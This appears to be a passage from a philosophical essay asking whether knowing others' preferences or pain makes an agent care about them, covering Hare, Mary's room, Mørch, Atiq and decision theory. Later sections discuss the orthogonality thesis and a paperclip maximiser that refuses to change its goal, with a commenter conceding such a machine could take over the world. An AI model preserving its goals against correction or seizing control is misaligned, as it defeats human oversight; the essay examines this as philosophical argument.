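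The restriction does little harm to Elstein's project, because he wants a theory of morality and gets a utilitarianism that counts people's interests instead of their raw preferences. But it seriously damages the sharing claim. I know that my confused counterpart wants the chocolate tub, and how much, or I would have nothing to correct. I still want him to have the strawberry. So I can know a preference accurately without having a matching one of my own, and Hare's claim about knowledge is not true in general.

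This does not help Jane much. The cow is not mistaken in wanting to avoid the knife, and her preference concerns her own life, so it passes Elstein's test as easily as the students' preferences do. Conditional reflection may still be true for sensible, self-regarding preferences like these. But it would be true because people normally care about the interests of anyone they think of as "I", which is more a fact about self-concern than about knowledge. The trickster can think of the widow as "she", so his self-concern need not extend to her.

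### Preferences that never meet

Even if conditional reflection is true of the students' preferences, the teacher can cycle to work without frustrating any preference in his table. His −3 is about what should happen if he were John, and he isn't John. G. F. Schueler and Ingmar Persson both noticed this gap, which Rabinowicz calls the No-Conflict Problem. Similarly, someone who wants coffee if she is in Rome and tea if she is in London has no conflicting desires to balance when she arrives in Rome. The motorist with his own bicycle was a misleading comparison because both of his preferences were about the same parking space on the same afternoon.

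Hare answered by appealing to the requirement that moral judgments be universal. The teacher cannot settle on "cycle in s1, but not in s2", since that is not a moral judgment. He has to find one prescription for all the cases, and Hare suggested that he try extending one of his preferences to the other cases. If John is the only student, the teacher extends his +4 from the actual case to s2, where it outweighs the −3. He can then prescribe cycling for both cases, which is also the utilitarian answer, because 4 − 3 = +1. Elstein thinks that Schueler overlooked this step, which makes the two preferences concern the same situation.

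When Mary is waiting too, this method gives the wrong answer. The teacher extends his +4 to s2, where it outweighs −3, and to s3, where it outweighs −2. Because he compares it with each opposing preference separately, he concludes that he ought to cycle, although the three preferences add up to −1. This method would let him keep a hundred students waiting, as long as none of them had a preference against it stronger than 3.

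Persson suggested that the teacher should pretend not to know which of the three situations is real and treat them as equally likely, an idea he borrowed from John Harsanyi's equal-chance model. Cycling then has an expected value of (4 − 3 − 2)/3 = −1/3, so the teacher drives. Hare did not adopt this suggestion because he wanted an account of moral reasoning without make-believe. Persson himself saw a problem with the pretence, since being rational normally requires using the information one has, and the teacher knows who he is.

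### The smallest change of mind

In 1996 Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg proposed a repair that doesn't require pretending. The teacher starts with the preferences (+4, −3, −2) and needs a single preference for all three cases, (*x*, *x*, *x*). They suggested he choose the *x* that changes his original preferences as little as possible, as a careful person who learns something new gives up only the old beliefs she must.

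If we measure the change by ordinary straight-line distance, which mathematicians call Euclidean, he has to minimise

(4 − *x*)² + (−3 − *x*)² + (−2 − *x*)² = 3*x*² + 2*x* + 29.

The minimum is at *x* = −1/3, which is the average of the three numbers, so the teacher ends up mildly opposed to cycling in every case. The average always minimises this kind of distance. Since an average is negative whenever the total is negative, the teacher will always agree with the utilitarian.

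But distance can also be measured as city-block distance, which adds up the separate changes, as when someone walks through a town where all the streets meet at right angles. Rabinowicz compares the two measures for the preferences (+6, 0, −3). Moving them all to 0 requires changes of 6, 0 and 3, a total of 9, while moving them to the average, +1, requires changes of 5, 1 and 4, a total of 10. By city-block distance, 0 is therefore closer. With three people the middle value is always the closest, so the answer would still be 0 if the +6 were +6,000. With two people at +3 and −2, every value between them is equally close, so the teacher gets no verdict.

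A third measure counts only the largest single change. Applied to the bicycle, it gives a different verdict from the other two:

| Measure of change | Result for (+4, −3, −2) | Result for (+6, 0, −3) |
|---|---|---|
| City-block | −2 | 0 |
| Euclidean | −1/3 | +1 |
| Largest single change | +1/2 | +1.5 |

On the last measure, the teacher ought to cycle. So whether Hare reaches the utilitarian answer depends on the choice of measure. He can't justify choosing the Euclidean measure on the grounds that it gives the utilitarian answer, because that answer is what he was trying to prove.

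Rabinowicz admitted that he did not know why the Euclidean measure leads to utilitarianism. It squares the differences, which gives extra weight to large ones and looks like a concern for fairness, yet utilitarians care only about the total. Elstein suggests that people already average when they settle conflicts among their own preferences, so the Euclidean measure extends to several people what each person does alone. This may be true, but it assumes that we should treat preferences about different people's positions like one person's competing wishes, and the No-Conflict Problem is a reason to doubt that.

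It is also unclear why the teacher should want to change her preferences as little as possible. Someone has a reason not to give up a belief needlessly, because she takes it to be true. Giving up a preference involves no such loss, unless preferences are beliefs about what is valuable. Rabinowicz offers a more modest reason, that large changes of preference may be harder to make than small ones.

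### Making each preference universal first

Elstein's own solution has the teacher universalize each preference separately before weighing any of them, so it requires no measure of distance. The +4, the −3 and the −2 then each apply in all three situations. In each situation the teacher now has three conflicting preferences, and balancing them gives +4 − 3 − 2 = −1. He ought to drive, because the two students' preferences now combine to outweigh his.

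For a moment, the teacher seems to accept both that he ought to cycle and that he ought not to. This is harmless if each "ought" is *pro tanto*, a consideration that others may outweigh. Rabinowicz thinks this version is closer to Hare and somewhat less question-begging than his own. But he could not say why the teacher should universalize each preference at this early stage, since a wish to ride a bicycle on a sunny day, unlike a final moral judgment, does not have to be universal.

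Elstein answers that counting a preference in moral deliberation means treating it as a moral reason, and that a moral reason in one situation must be a reason in any situation like it. He adds that nobody can seriously think morality should disregard their own preferences, and by this stage the −3 is one of the teacher's own preferences. This seems a good answer for a teacher who is already asking what he morally ought to do. But if someone only wants to know how annoyed John will be, it gives them no reason to ask that question.

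### What knowledge contributes

Zeno Vendler thought that Hare could do without most of these steps. He argued that when the teacher imagines being John, he imagines the one real situation from John's point of view, not a second situation in which he has changed places with someone. All three preferences are then about the same event, so they conflict and he can balance them at once. On this account, the teacher would get from knowledge to impartial concern without any demand for universal judgments, which is nearly what Pearce believed.

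Rabinowicz thinks that Vendler removes one problem and creates a worse one. Conditional reflection depends on self-concern, which is people's care for themselves in any circumstances they might be in. If imagining John's point of view is not imagining *oneself* in different circumstances, self-concern does not extend to it, and the teacher has no reason to acquire John's preference. Elstein replies that a person's self-interest attaches to points of view, so Hare's argument can survive even if Vendler is right that there is only one situation. But he rejects Vendler's shortcut because, if it worked, understanding what it is to have a preference would be enough to commit a person to utilitarianism. He finds that absurd, though Pearce might not. Elstein also notes that Vendler explicitly assumes that morality is indifferent between points of view, which is a moral premise rather than a piece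 of knowledge.

So even on Hare's own account, knowledge gives the teacher only the right-hand column of his table, a −3 and a −2 about situations that will never happen. These bear on his actual journey because of the requirement that he prescribe the same thing for every role, which applies only to someone who makes a moral judgment. Munzer (1984), in *Intuition and Security in Moral Philosophy*, notes that Hare admitted he could not rule out the amoralist, who refrains from making moral judgments altogether.

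Critics have also doubted that Hare's argument works for people who do make moral judgments. Munzer thinks that Hare's utilitarianism rests on a substantive moral intuition, despite his arguments. Sobel, in *'Objective Prescriptions', a Possible 'Patch' for Universal Prescriptivism*, denies that Hare's premises are true merely because of what "ought" and "I" mean. Daskal (2019), in *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*, defends a restricted argument like Hare's, which puts important constraints on moral judgments but does not lead to utilitarianism by itself. Daskal is ambivalent about whether conditional reflection holds for preferences at all. He is more comfortable applying it to what people would prescribe, because they can step back from a prescription and assess it, and he is not sure they can do this with a preference.

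The trickster can accept everything Hare says about knowledge. He may prefer, as strongly as the widow does, that nobody take his savings if he were a lonely old woman with grandchildren. But he is not her, and he has no opinion about what anyone ought to do, so this preference gives him no reason to leave her money alone.

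## Whether understanding pain requires being moved by it

Hare's argument did not rule out the trickster robbing the widow. Pearce thought pain was different, because anyone who really knows what agony is like will be against it, no matter who is suffering.

He argued for this in the exchange about Jane and, a year earlier, in *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), a paper about minds far more intelligent than ours. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

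1. Agony is bad for whoever is in it, because of what agony is.
2. What agony is like is a fact about the world, so anyone who has not grasped it is missing a fact.
3. Anyone who has grasped what agony is like is moved to oppose it, even in someone else.
4. Therefore an agent that understood all minds would not be indifferent to them.

To support premise 1, Pearce compared agony with a taste for paperclips. Suppose scientists condition a man to adore paperclips. If he then studies his own brain and learns that their appeal comes entirely from his pleasure centres, he may stop thinking they matter. But a man's agony will be just as bad for him however much neuroscience he learns.

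To support premise 2, Pearce distinguished the formal properties of a mind from its subjective ones. A computer without consciousness might process a perfect description of a suffering brain without knowing what suffering is like. In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, an excerpt from the 2012 paper, he describes people's inability to take in another's point of view as "an intellectual failure to grasp an objective feature of the natural world". He thinks ordinary people share this inability with sociopaths.

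Premise 3 is the sharing claim applied to pain. People with mirror-touch synaesthesia feel touches that they see on others. Pearce imagined a mind with a much more general form of this condition, and argued that nobody could casually hurt others while feeling their pain as her own. This is probably true, but premise 3 is about someone who knows what the pain is like, and she may be able to know this without feeling the pain herself.

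Another commenter in the 2013 exchange, trying to state Pearce's case as strongly as possible, saw that it depends on two separate questions: whether pain can be felt without motivating, and whether knowing every fact about a mind requires experiencing its states or only representing them. An agent could understand the cow's agony and remain indifferent if it could feel the agony without being motivated by it, or if it could know all about the agony without feeling it.

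### Pain that does not bother the person in it

In 1980 the philosopher David Lewis described a madman who feels pain just as other people do, but whose pain has strange causes and effects. Moderate exercise on an empty stomach causes it. It turns his thoughts to mathematics and makes him cross his legs and snap his fingers, and he has no wish to be rid of it. If such a man is possible, someone can know from experience exactly what pain is like without wanting to stop even his own.

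Lewis thought that the madman's state counts as pain because the same state plays pain's usual role in the rest of his species. On this account the madman can be an exception, but it is doubtful whether everyone could be like him. Other philosophers say that a state with none of pain's usual effects is not pain, even if the madman sincerely calls it that. Their view helps Pearce, but if "pain" just means a state that makes its subject try to escape, then pain moves its subject by definition, and we have learned nothing about whether a particular feeling must have that effect.

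Yudkowsky tried to explain why the feeling and the pull seem inseparable. In his view, a mind has some internal code for how strongly it is motivated to do something, and the apparent goodness of happiness is how that code seems to the mind. When Pearce imagines another mind that fully understands happiness, he has to use his own mind to do it, so he pictures the code having the same effect as it has in him. A differently built mind could have an accurate description of the code and feel no pull, much as a programmer can read "delete this file" on a printout without deleting anything.

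Pearce answered that the brain seems to handle wanting and liking in separate systems. He wrote that disabling the dopamine system while delivering opioid drugs directly to two small regions of the brain can produce bliss without desire, and that boosting dopamine while blocking the opioid system can produce desire without pleasure. Neither should be possible if pleasure is only how motivation feels from the inside. Yudkowsky replied that a heroin user who wants nothing during the high still wants heroin when he thinks about it afterwards. He added that a being with no desires left would not be happy, even if we mistook its state for happiness. He admitted that he was near the limit of what he could say with confidence.

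The separation of wanting from liking seems to count against the simplest version of Yudkowsky's diagnosis, but it is also a problem for Pearce. If someone can feel bliss without being drawn to it, then at least one intense feeling can occur without motivating the person who has it, and Pearce needs a reason to think agony is different. There may be one, since the findings he cited are about pleasure, and it is harder to imagine someone in agony who wants nothing.

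Premise 1 could still be true even if the madman is possible. In *Pain, Dislike, and Experience*, the philosopher Guy Kahane considers the common view that people only happen to dislike the sensation of pain, and that it isn't bad in itself when they don't dislike it. He argues that someone who holds this view can still say that pain, when it is bad, is bad because of how it feels. So agony may be bad by its nature for nearly everyone who feels it, yet leave some possible mind unmoved.

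### What Mary learns

Even if nobody could feel agony without wanting it to stop, an agent might know all about agony without feeling it, just as a vet can diagnose lameness in a horse without being lame. Yudkowsky made a similar point that a machine can build an efficient model for predicting creatures that feel pain without having to change its own design so that it feels pain too.

Frank Jackson's story of Mary, first published in 1982, is the usual reason for doubting that such a model could be complete. Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that some facts are not physical, so physicalism, the doctrine that the world is entirely physical, is false.

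In *Phenomenal Knowledge Why*, the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch retells Mary's story with pain. In this version, Mary knows everything about the physiology of pain but has never felt any. After her release from her room, she badly burns her hand, and only then does she seem to learn what pain is like.

Pearce needs only for Mary to have been ignorant of something before the burn, not for physicalism to be false. Howell (2007), in *The Knowledge Argument and Objectivity*, offers him a more useful version of the argument, in which Mary knows all the *objective* information about the world and still gains understanding when she leaves her room. But this version is hard to reconcile with Pearce's advice that Jane should adopt a God's-eye view, the kind science aspires to. If Howell is right, someone could have all the information available from that viewpoint and still not know what the knife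 feels like to the cow.

Nida-Rümelin (1995), in *What Mary Couldn't Know*, describes Mary's apparent new knowledge as being, more specifically, about what other people's visual experiences are like. This is promising for Pearce, because a burn on Mary's own hand would then also teach her about everyone else's burns. Philosophers disagree, though, about whether she learns any fact at all:

| What Mary gains from the burn | What she lacked before it | Was she ignorant of a fact? |
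|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of a fact that is not physical | That fact | Yes |
| Abilities to recognise, remember and imagine pain | Some skills | No |
| A new concept of a physical state she already knew about | A way of thinking | No |
| Direct acquaintance with pain | Contact with the thing itself | No, though she did not know the thing |

Lewis and Laurence Nemirow proposed the account in the second row. Lewis included the ability to predict one's own behaviour by imagining a situation. For example, someone who has tasted Vegemite can easily tell whether he would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream.

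If Lewis and Nemirow are right, premise 2 is false as it stands. Before the burn, Mary was like someone who has read every book about swimming but has never been in the water. She lacked a skill, and lacking a skill is not a mistake about the world. The same would be true of a machine that had never felt anything, so Pearce could no longer accuse it of being ignorant of a fact.

He could reply that lacking a skill often leads to false beliefs. Someone who can't imagine a migraine may think his colleague is making a fuss. This is a good reply about ordinary people, but Mary already knows what people with migraines will do and how much they will pay for relief. Her beliefs about how much they mind could be as accurate as anyone's. Someone who has the skill may also not use it, since Jane may be able to imagine a cut throat but choose to read the menu instead.

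Brian Loar and David Papineau defended accounts of the kind in the third row, on which Mary learns to think about a familiar fact in a new way. Her discovery can still matter, because a new way of thinking can change what a person does. Mørch recalls John Perry's story about following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper who was making a mess, until he realised that the torn sack was in his own trolley. He then stopped looking and rearranged the sack. Pearce could say that feeling pain similarly leads someone to think about the known facts in a way that makes her act. But as Mørch points out, Perry's realisation explains what he did only because he also wanted not to make a mess.

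Some of Pearce's sympathisers accept that an agent can be powerful without this kind of understanding. In a comment under Pearce's excerpt, G Gordon Worley III objected that Pearce was assuming a superintelligence would understand others as people do, with the same machinery it uses to model itself. A user posting as algekalipso replied, conceding that a machine without consciousness could take over the world, but maintaining that it would still fail to understand other points of view and could not explore unfamiliar kinds of experience. A machine that can take over the world presumably has a good world model. If so, Pearce's charge of ignorance is about phenomenal knowledge, which a machine could lack without predicting anyone's behaviour less accurately.

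Even if Jackson is right that Mary learns a new fact, it does not follow that knowing this fact hurts. A week later her hand has healed, and she can sit comfortably and remember what the burn was like. She may be careful around stoves, but she has nothing like the urge that made her pull her hand away. If she can know what her own past pain was like without being in pain, she can presumably know what the cow's pain is like in the same way.

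A defender of Pearce could insist that memory gives her only a faint copy of the pain, and that a full understanding would be as vivid as the burn. The commenter who separated the two questions suggested that, even then, a machine might contain a part that feels the cow's pain and wants to spare cows, but keep that part from influencing anything else. Or it might accurately represent one feeling by means of a quite different one. It is unclear whether the machine as a whole would then understand the cow. If it could read off all the information it needed about the cow's pain, it would be odd to say that it lacked a fact. But if understanding means that the pain must affect the machine's own feelings and choices, then premise 3 is true by definition.

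### What a first pain could teach

Perhaps Mary learns that she has a reason to act. In *Feeling pain for the very first time*, Kahane (2009) adapts Jackson's argument to attack internalism, roughly the view that a person's reasons for acting depend on what she wants or could come to want. He argues that someone who feels pain for the first time gains normative knowledge, which is knowledge of what is good or bad or of what there is reason to do, and that internalism can't explain this. Mary does seem to discover a reason to take her hand off the stove, rather than first acquiring a desire and then working out that she has a reason to satisfy it.

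A sceptic can deny that there is any normative fact to discover. David Chalmers wrote that we can deny that moral facts exist because they do not force themselves on us, but that we cannot deny what we feel. Kahane found this odd, because the badness of pain does seem to force itself on us, through a feeling. Mørch thinks a physicalist might still answer Kahane with a version of Lewis and Nemirow's reply. Perhaps Mary has only gained an ability to condemn pain or to tell people to avoid it, and this ability is mistaken for knowledge of a normative fact.

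According to Mørch, Kahane holds that a person's first pain teaches her both why pain is bad and why we should not inflict it on others. A natural argument from the first lesson to the second is that if Mary's burn is bad because of how it feels, and other people's burns feel the same, then theirs are bad too. But an egoist can accept this and still say that each person's pain is bad for that person, and gives only that person a reason to avoid it.

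The argument may also help Pearce less than it seems to, because he needs Mary to be *moved*. If Kahane is right that her reasons do not depend on her motives, she might have a reason to spare others pain, and even know that she has it, without wanting to. Someone could deny that anyone can recognise a reason without being moved by it, but that would need a separate argument.

Kinakin (2024), in *Essays in the Philosophy of Motivation, Normativity, and Self-knowledge*, takes seriously the idea that people can know normative facts by introspection, such as that their own unpleasant pain is bad for them. This supports premise 1, but Mary can't learn anything about the cow's mind by introspection alone.

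Mørch thinks that Mary also learns from her first pain why people do avoid pain, apart from whether they should. She contrasts this with physics. A scientist can explain a law of chemistry by citing a law of physics, but no one can explain why the most basic laws of physics hold, and we can easily imagine different ones. After burning her hand, Mary understands that people avoid burns because burns feel like *this*, and she needs no further explanation.

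Mørch adds a less educated character, Maya, who has never felt pain and doesn't know that people avoid it. Maya steps barefoot on a sharp nail, and from this one experience she can predict that she and everyone else who has this feeling will try to avoid it, unless they have a reason not to. Predicting a law of physics, by contrast, always relies at some point on repeated observations. Mørch concludes that pain has a power to make people avoid it, that it has this power because of how it feels, and that physical knowledge leaves this out.

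By "pain" she means pain with its usual unpleasantness, which excludes the pains that some patients report not minding. She doesn't define it by its effects. She claims that *if* pain has effects because of how it feels, we can't imagine it making people seek more of it when they have no other motive. She allows that we can conceive of pain having no effects, or of some external law of nature connecting it with something else. Lewis's madman is therefore still conceivable, as long as the feel of his pain isn't what makes him snap his fingers. She also discusses Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers, imaginary creatures who are intelligent and conscious but only observe the weather and never try to do anything about it. If such creatures are possible, she would restrict her claim to subjects that can act.

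Lewis could say that Maya has merely gained another predictive ability, as the Vegemite eater did. Mørch grants that evolution might have given people this ability. Infants seem to expect that one object can't move another without touching it, which may also be an inherited bias. But we can imagine objects moving each other at a distance if we try, and we see no reason why they shouldn't. With pain, we seem to understand why it leads to avoidance, and she doubts that a mere ability could account for this. She says that physicalists who think the understanding is an illusion must give a reason to dismiss it. Yudkowsky's diagnosis may provide one. If the awfulness of pain is how a mind's own motivation seems from the inside, the connection between awfulness and avoidance would look self-evident to that mind, whether or not it held for all minds.

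Even if Mørch is right, her argument doesn't show that understanding other people's pain requires being moved by it. Maya predicts that each person will try to avoid their own pain. A torturer relies on this knowledge when he makes a threat. He can fully understand, from having once burned his own hand, why his victim will do anything to make the pain stop, and still be averse only to burning himself again.

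### Having someone else's pain

In *Knowledge by Acquaintance & Impartial Virtue*, Emad Atiq tries to show that indifference to other people's suffering is a kind of ignorance. He wants to do this without assuming that moral facts exist, since people who think morality is a fraud would not accept an argument that relied on that assumption.

He starts from Bertrand Russell's idea of knowledge by acquaintance, which means knowing a thing by perceiving it directly. Earl Conee and Michael Tye used the same idea to explain what Mary gains. Someone with a dull headache knows that headache by acquaintance, and no number of true beliefs about it could replace this. Two people's headaches may feel exactly alike, but they are still two headaches, and each person is acquainted only with her own. A surgeon may see the injury causing his patient pain, but he isn't acquainted with the pain.

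Atiq takes suffering to include both a pain and a felt aversion to it. Suppose the widow has a toothache, and the trickster becomes directly aware of both her toothache and her aversion to it. Atiq argues that the trickster would then be averse to her toothache himself, because nothing in the feel of an aversion marks it as belonging to a particular person. David Hume reported that when he looked into himself he found only particular perceptions, such as heat or pain, and never a self that had them. Atiq thinks this may go too far, but he needs only a weaker claim. We can imagine two people who share a brain and feel the same headache, each as her own. In the same way, the trickster would feel the widow's aversion as his.

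The conjoined twins Krista and Tatiana may be a real case of something like this. A band of neural tissue connects their brains, and when they had a headache, they howled at precisely the same moment. But after they fell while sledging, Krista reported that she felt her sister's pain and that it did not hurt her. Their mother said that both girls eventually cried. Atiq is not sure what to make of the case, but thinks it more likely that Krista felt a milder pain or that the connection did not carry the whole feeling. If Krista's report was accurate, she felt someone else's pain without minding it, although she may not have been acquainted with her sister's aversion.

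That qualification shows how much Atiq's argument depends on the aversion. If being acquainted with an aversion means feeling it, of course the trickster would be averse. This is probably the most secure form of the sharing claim, but it covers only knowledge that consists in having the other person's suffering, not the trickster's ordinary knowledge that the widow has a toothache and that toothaches are horrible.

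The argument also applies to desires that nobody would want to share. Someone acquainted with a sadist's desire to hurt people would presumably feel that desire too. Atiq answers that an agent acquainted with everyone would also feel the victims' suffering, which would outweigh the sadist's desire, much as it does in a utilitarian's calculation. He adds that sadists probably want to hurt people because they aren't acquainted with their victims' suffering.

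Atiq argues that someone in pain usually just wants *this pain* to stop, without thinking about whose it is. He is responding to the objection that the trickster would call a dentist only to end his own discomfort, not out of moral regard for the widow. He does not claim that the trickster would deserve moral praise. The trickster also might not act on his aversion, since a stronger desire could override it.

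Atiq himself raises the biggest difficulty, which is that nobody seems ever to have been acquainted with another person's pain, and such acquaintance may be impossible. He argues that an impossibility can still explain something. For example, Sam may fail to win a mathematics prize because no one could have proved the proposition he was working on. So our lack of acquaintance with other people's pain may explain why we all care less about it than about our own. However, a devoted nurse is no better acquainted with the widow's toothache than the trickster is, so this lack of acquaintance cannot explain why she cares and he doesn't.

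Atiq uses empathy to separate them. A nurse who feels distress at the widow's pain is acquainted only with her own distress, but this resembles acquaintance with the widow's pain and is similarly hard to bear. She could end her distress by helping the widow, distracting herself or taking an anti-empathy pill. Atiq thinks taking the pill would be an intellectual failing, like believing something because it is comforting. If she keeps her distress and helps, Atiq thinks she shows intellectual courage, a willingness to hold on to painful knowledge.

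One objection is that people lose acquaintance with things all the time by looking at something else, which isn't cowardly. Atiq agrees, but distinguishes losing interest in a thing from turning away because it is hard to bear. Another objection is that the nurse who takes the pill gives up no knowledge of the widow, because she was only acquainted with her own distress. Atiq replies that empathy doesn't feel this way, and that even people who do experience it this way have some reason to try to imagine the other person's pain more fully, if only to exercise their courage.

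This is a reasonable criticism of someone who feels the widow's distress and flees from it. But the trickster sits beside her and is quite comfortable listening to every detail about the tooth, so he isn't turning away from anything he finds hard to bear. Atiq can say the trickster is missing a chance to practise intellectual courage, but the trickster could accept this and still be right about how much her tooth hurts.

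## Whether a rational agent must give weight to the preferences it represents

Suppose Jane knows that the cow wants to live, and how badly. According to the weighing claim, she must then give the cow's preference some weight if she is rational. The standard formula of decision theory doesn't require this, and a numerical example about her dinner shows why.

This time the restaurant also serves a meatless substitute, which Jane likes almost as much as beef. The burger is worth 10 to her and the substitute 9. If she orders the burger, the cow loses 500. Pearce's objection needs a common scale for these values, and the example assumes one for the sake of argument.

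| What Jane orders | Value to Jane | Value to the cow | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The burger | 10 | −500 | −490 |
| The substitute | 9 | 0 | 9 |

In the formula for expected utility,

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) · u(*a*, *s*),

the cow's wishes come under P, with Jane's other beliefs about the world, while Jane's own wants determine u. Suppose she is only 60% sure that cattle mind slaughter. Her u counts nothing but her own dinner, so the burger's expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 10. If she then reads a book about cattle and becomes certain, it is still 10. She has learned something true and important about the cow, and she orders the same meal.

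The cow's preference could still matter to her indirectly. If Jane had to lead the animal onto the truck herself, knowing that it would bolt might put her off beef. Otherwise the preference has to appear in u, for example like this:

u = (value to Jane) + *w* × (value to the cow)

If the weight *w* is 0, Jane orders the burger. If *w* is 1, she goes by the sum in the last column and orders the substitute. She switches when 10 − 500*w* falls below 9, that is, when *w* is more than 0.002, so a very slight concern for the cow would change her order. But with a *w* of 0.001, she would satisfy the weighing claim and still order the burger.

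A selfish Jane and an impartial Jane can agree about every fact, including how the cow feels. They expect to observe the same things, so no observation could show that one of them is wrong. In *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?*, Pearce wrote that an ideal agent would choose the act with the highest expected utility, not one with extremely low expected utility. He must have had the last column in mind. But expected utility is always calculated from a particular utility function, and the formula doesn't determine whose preferences that function includes.

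### A machine that knows and doesn't care

Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser has the same structure as the selfish Jane, with paperclips in place of dinner. Yudkowsky thought it would know someone's deepest secrets if it needed them to persuade him. It could also work out why philosophers write papers about consciousness. All of this knowledge would go into P, but u would still count only paperclips.

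Yudkowsky pointed out that if a clever machine considered changing its own goal, it would judge the change by the goal it already had. A machine built to maximize paperclips, for example, would decide not to start caring about people if doing so would lead to fewer paperclips.

Pearce held that nobody can grasp what agony is like without opposing it, and he asked how discovering agony could leave the machine's "utility function / world-model" unchanged. Joining the two terms obscures the dispute, because a discovery certainly ought to change the machine's world model but may not have to change its utility function.

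*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends the general principle, called the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent has for its own sake. A brilliant machine might have no final goal except to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system may be unable to have complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

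The thesis gets some support from David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone without a desire. If he was right, learning facts would never be enough to give a machine a new goal. Bostrom adds that the thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong. Perhaps some beliefs do motivate by themselves, but a strong enough desire for paperclips could override them, or a machine could be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. (A machine that felt the pull of such a belief and overrode it would actually satisfy the weighing claim, since it would have given the belief some weight.)

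Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future normally, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. The man would rather have great suffering on a Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this man irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on this, because the man could be an excellent planner either way.

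The orthogonality thesis does not refute the claim that a rational agent must give weight to the preferences it represents, because that claim is about rationality. If the thesis is true, a mind can predict and plan very well while giving other minds' preferences no weight. Someone could still call that mind irrational, but they would be criticizing its goals, not its model of the world.

Müller and Cannon identify the orthogonality thesis as one of two premises in the standard argument that artificial intelligence threatens humanity's existence. Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, reports their argument that even humans can step back from their goals and ask whether these are reasonable and morally defensible. Dung explains that an opponent of the thesis has to show that moral reasoning and knowledge limit which final goals a system can have. A machine might write excellent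 papers on ethics and still have making paperclips as its final goal. People who give up a goal because they find it indefensible usually care about something else, such as being fair, that counts against it. It is not obvious what would count against a machine's goal if it had no others.

### Working out what to want

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that few machines would start with one clear goal. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" is too vague to act on, because it leaves open whether staples count, or clips that are 20 nanometres long or so flimsy that they would snap when used. Programmers could answer some of these questions in advance, but there would always be more, so the machine would have to learn what its final goal was.

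It looks impossible for a machine to learn a new final goal. If it revises its goal because the old one fell short of some standard, then meeting that standard was its real goal all along. If it revises its goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma, and he thinks an agent can escape it by trying to make its vague goals and its beliefs fit together. Coherence can guide the agent without being a further goal. People seem to do something like this when they work out what they really want, as Scrooge did when he came to value cheerful company over money.

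Petersen then argues that an agent's goals have to cohere over time, because a coherent agent has to be able to rely on its later selves. He uses an example from the philosopher Sharon Street, who imagined a woman named Hortense who, like the man in Parfit's example, doesn't care what happens to her on future Tuesdays. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. But she knows she will be horrified when the day comes and cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital, and her Tuesday self will remember every detail of the plan.

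Software can copy itself, though, and there may be no fact about which copy is the later self. Petersen concludes that a machine would have to coordinate with all its successors, and would see that it was itself a successor of its designers. To find out what its goal was, it would look at what they wanted, and then at the goals of the people who had shaped theirs. Since there is no sharp line at which to stop, the machine would end up looking for coherence among everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

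Learning what one's makers wanted probably doesn't give one a reason to want it too. Many people know that natural selection shaped them to leave descendants, and they use contraception without feeling they have misunderstood their own goals. A machine would have a reason to consult its designers if its goal were to make whatever *they* meant by paperclips, but that goal is already defined in terms of their preferences. The lack of a sharp line doesn't help much either, since people can tell noon from midnight even though no sharp line separates day from night.

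Coherence might also lead an agent to terrible goals. Petersen mentions Allan Gibbard's objection to philosophers who think coherence alone makes an agent moral, which is that a Caligula who wanted as much suffering as possible could be thoroughly coherent. Petersen also admits that his argument does not cover a machine whose goal is simple enough to program exactly, such as making clips of one specified alloy, shape and size. He puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at about 30%.

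His argument may work better for Jane. Her idea of a good dinner is vague, and it may include not feeling ashamed afterwards. If so, thinking hard about the cow could show her that she never really wanted the burger. But this would work only because she already had some qualms about cruelty.

### The Earth at the centre of physics

Pearce thought that Jane was making the same kind of mistake as people who once put the Earth at the centre of the universe because that is how the sky looks from the ground. He argues in *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* that a bias towards humans has no more place in decision theory than a bias towards the Earth has in physics. Jane feels as though she is at the centre of the world because this feeling helped her ancestors spread their genes. He thought that if she took science seriously, she would see that no perspective is privileged, and she would act on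 the stronger preference.

If Jane thinks that her wishes matter more than the cow's from an objective point of view, she may have a false belief, like an astronomer who puts the Earth at the centre. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued similarly against an egoist who claims that his own happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, because from there it can't be more important than anyone else's equal happiness. But Sidgwick saw that the egoist can refuse to make this claim. Jane can likewise say, truthfully, only that she cares more about her dinner than about the cow.

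One commenter in the 2013 exchange pointed out that a robot is also at the centre of its own world, because its sensors are there. He did not think that seeing things from one's own position was an illusion. Another commenter added that even the most altruistic person sees everything from her own position, so having a point of view doesn't make a person selfish. Pearce replied that few people openly believe they are the centre of the universe, but that how people treat other creatures suggests an unspoken bias of this kind.

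He may well be right about that, but getting rid of the bias would not give Jane a new goal. A map with no "you are here" arrow shows the restaurant and the slaughterhouse without favouring either, and for the same reason it doesn't help her decide where to go. Similarly, Jane's wish for beef has no special importance from an impartial point of view, but neither does a rule that the strongest preference should win.

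Pearce also drew a comparison with a patient whose brain hemispheres no longer communicate. He thought it would be irrational for this patient to favour one hemisphere's preferences over the other's. That is plausible, but probably because we think of both hemispheres as belonging to one person who has to live with the result, whereas Jane does not have to live with what happens to the cow.

### If harming cows really is bad

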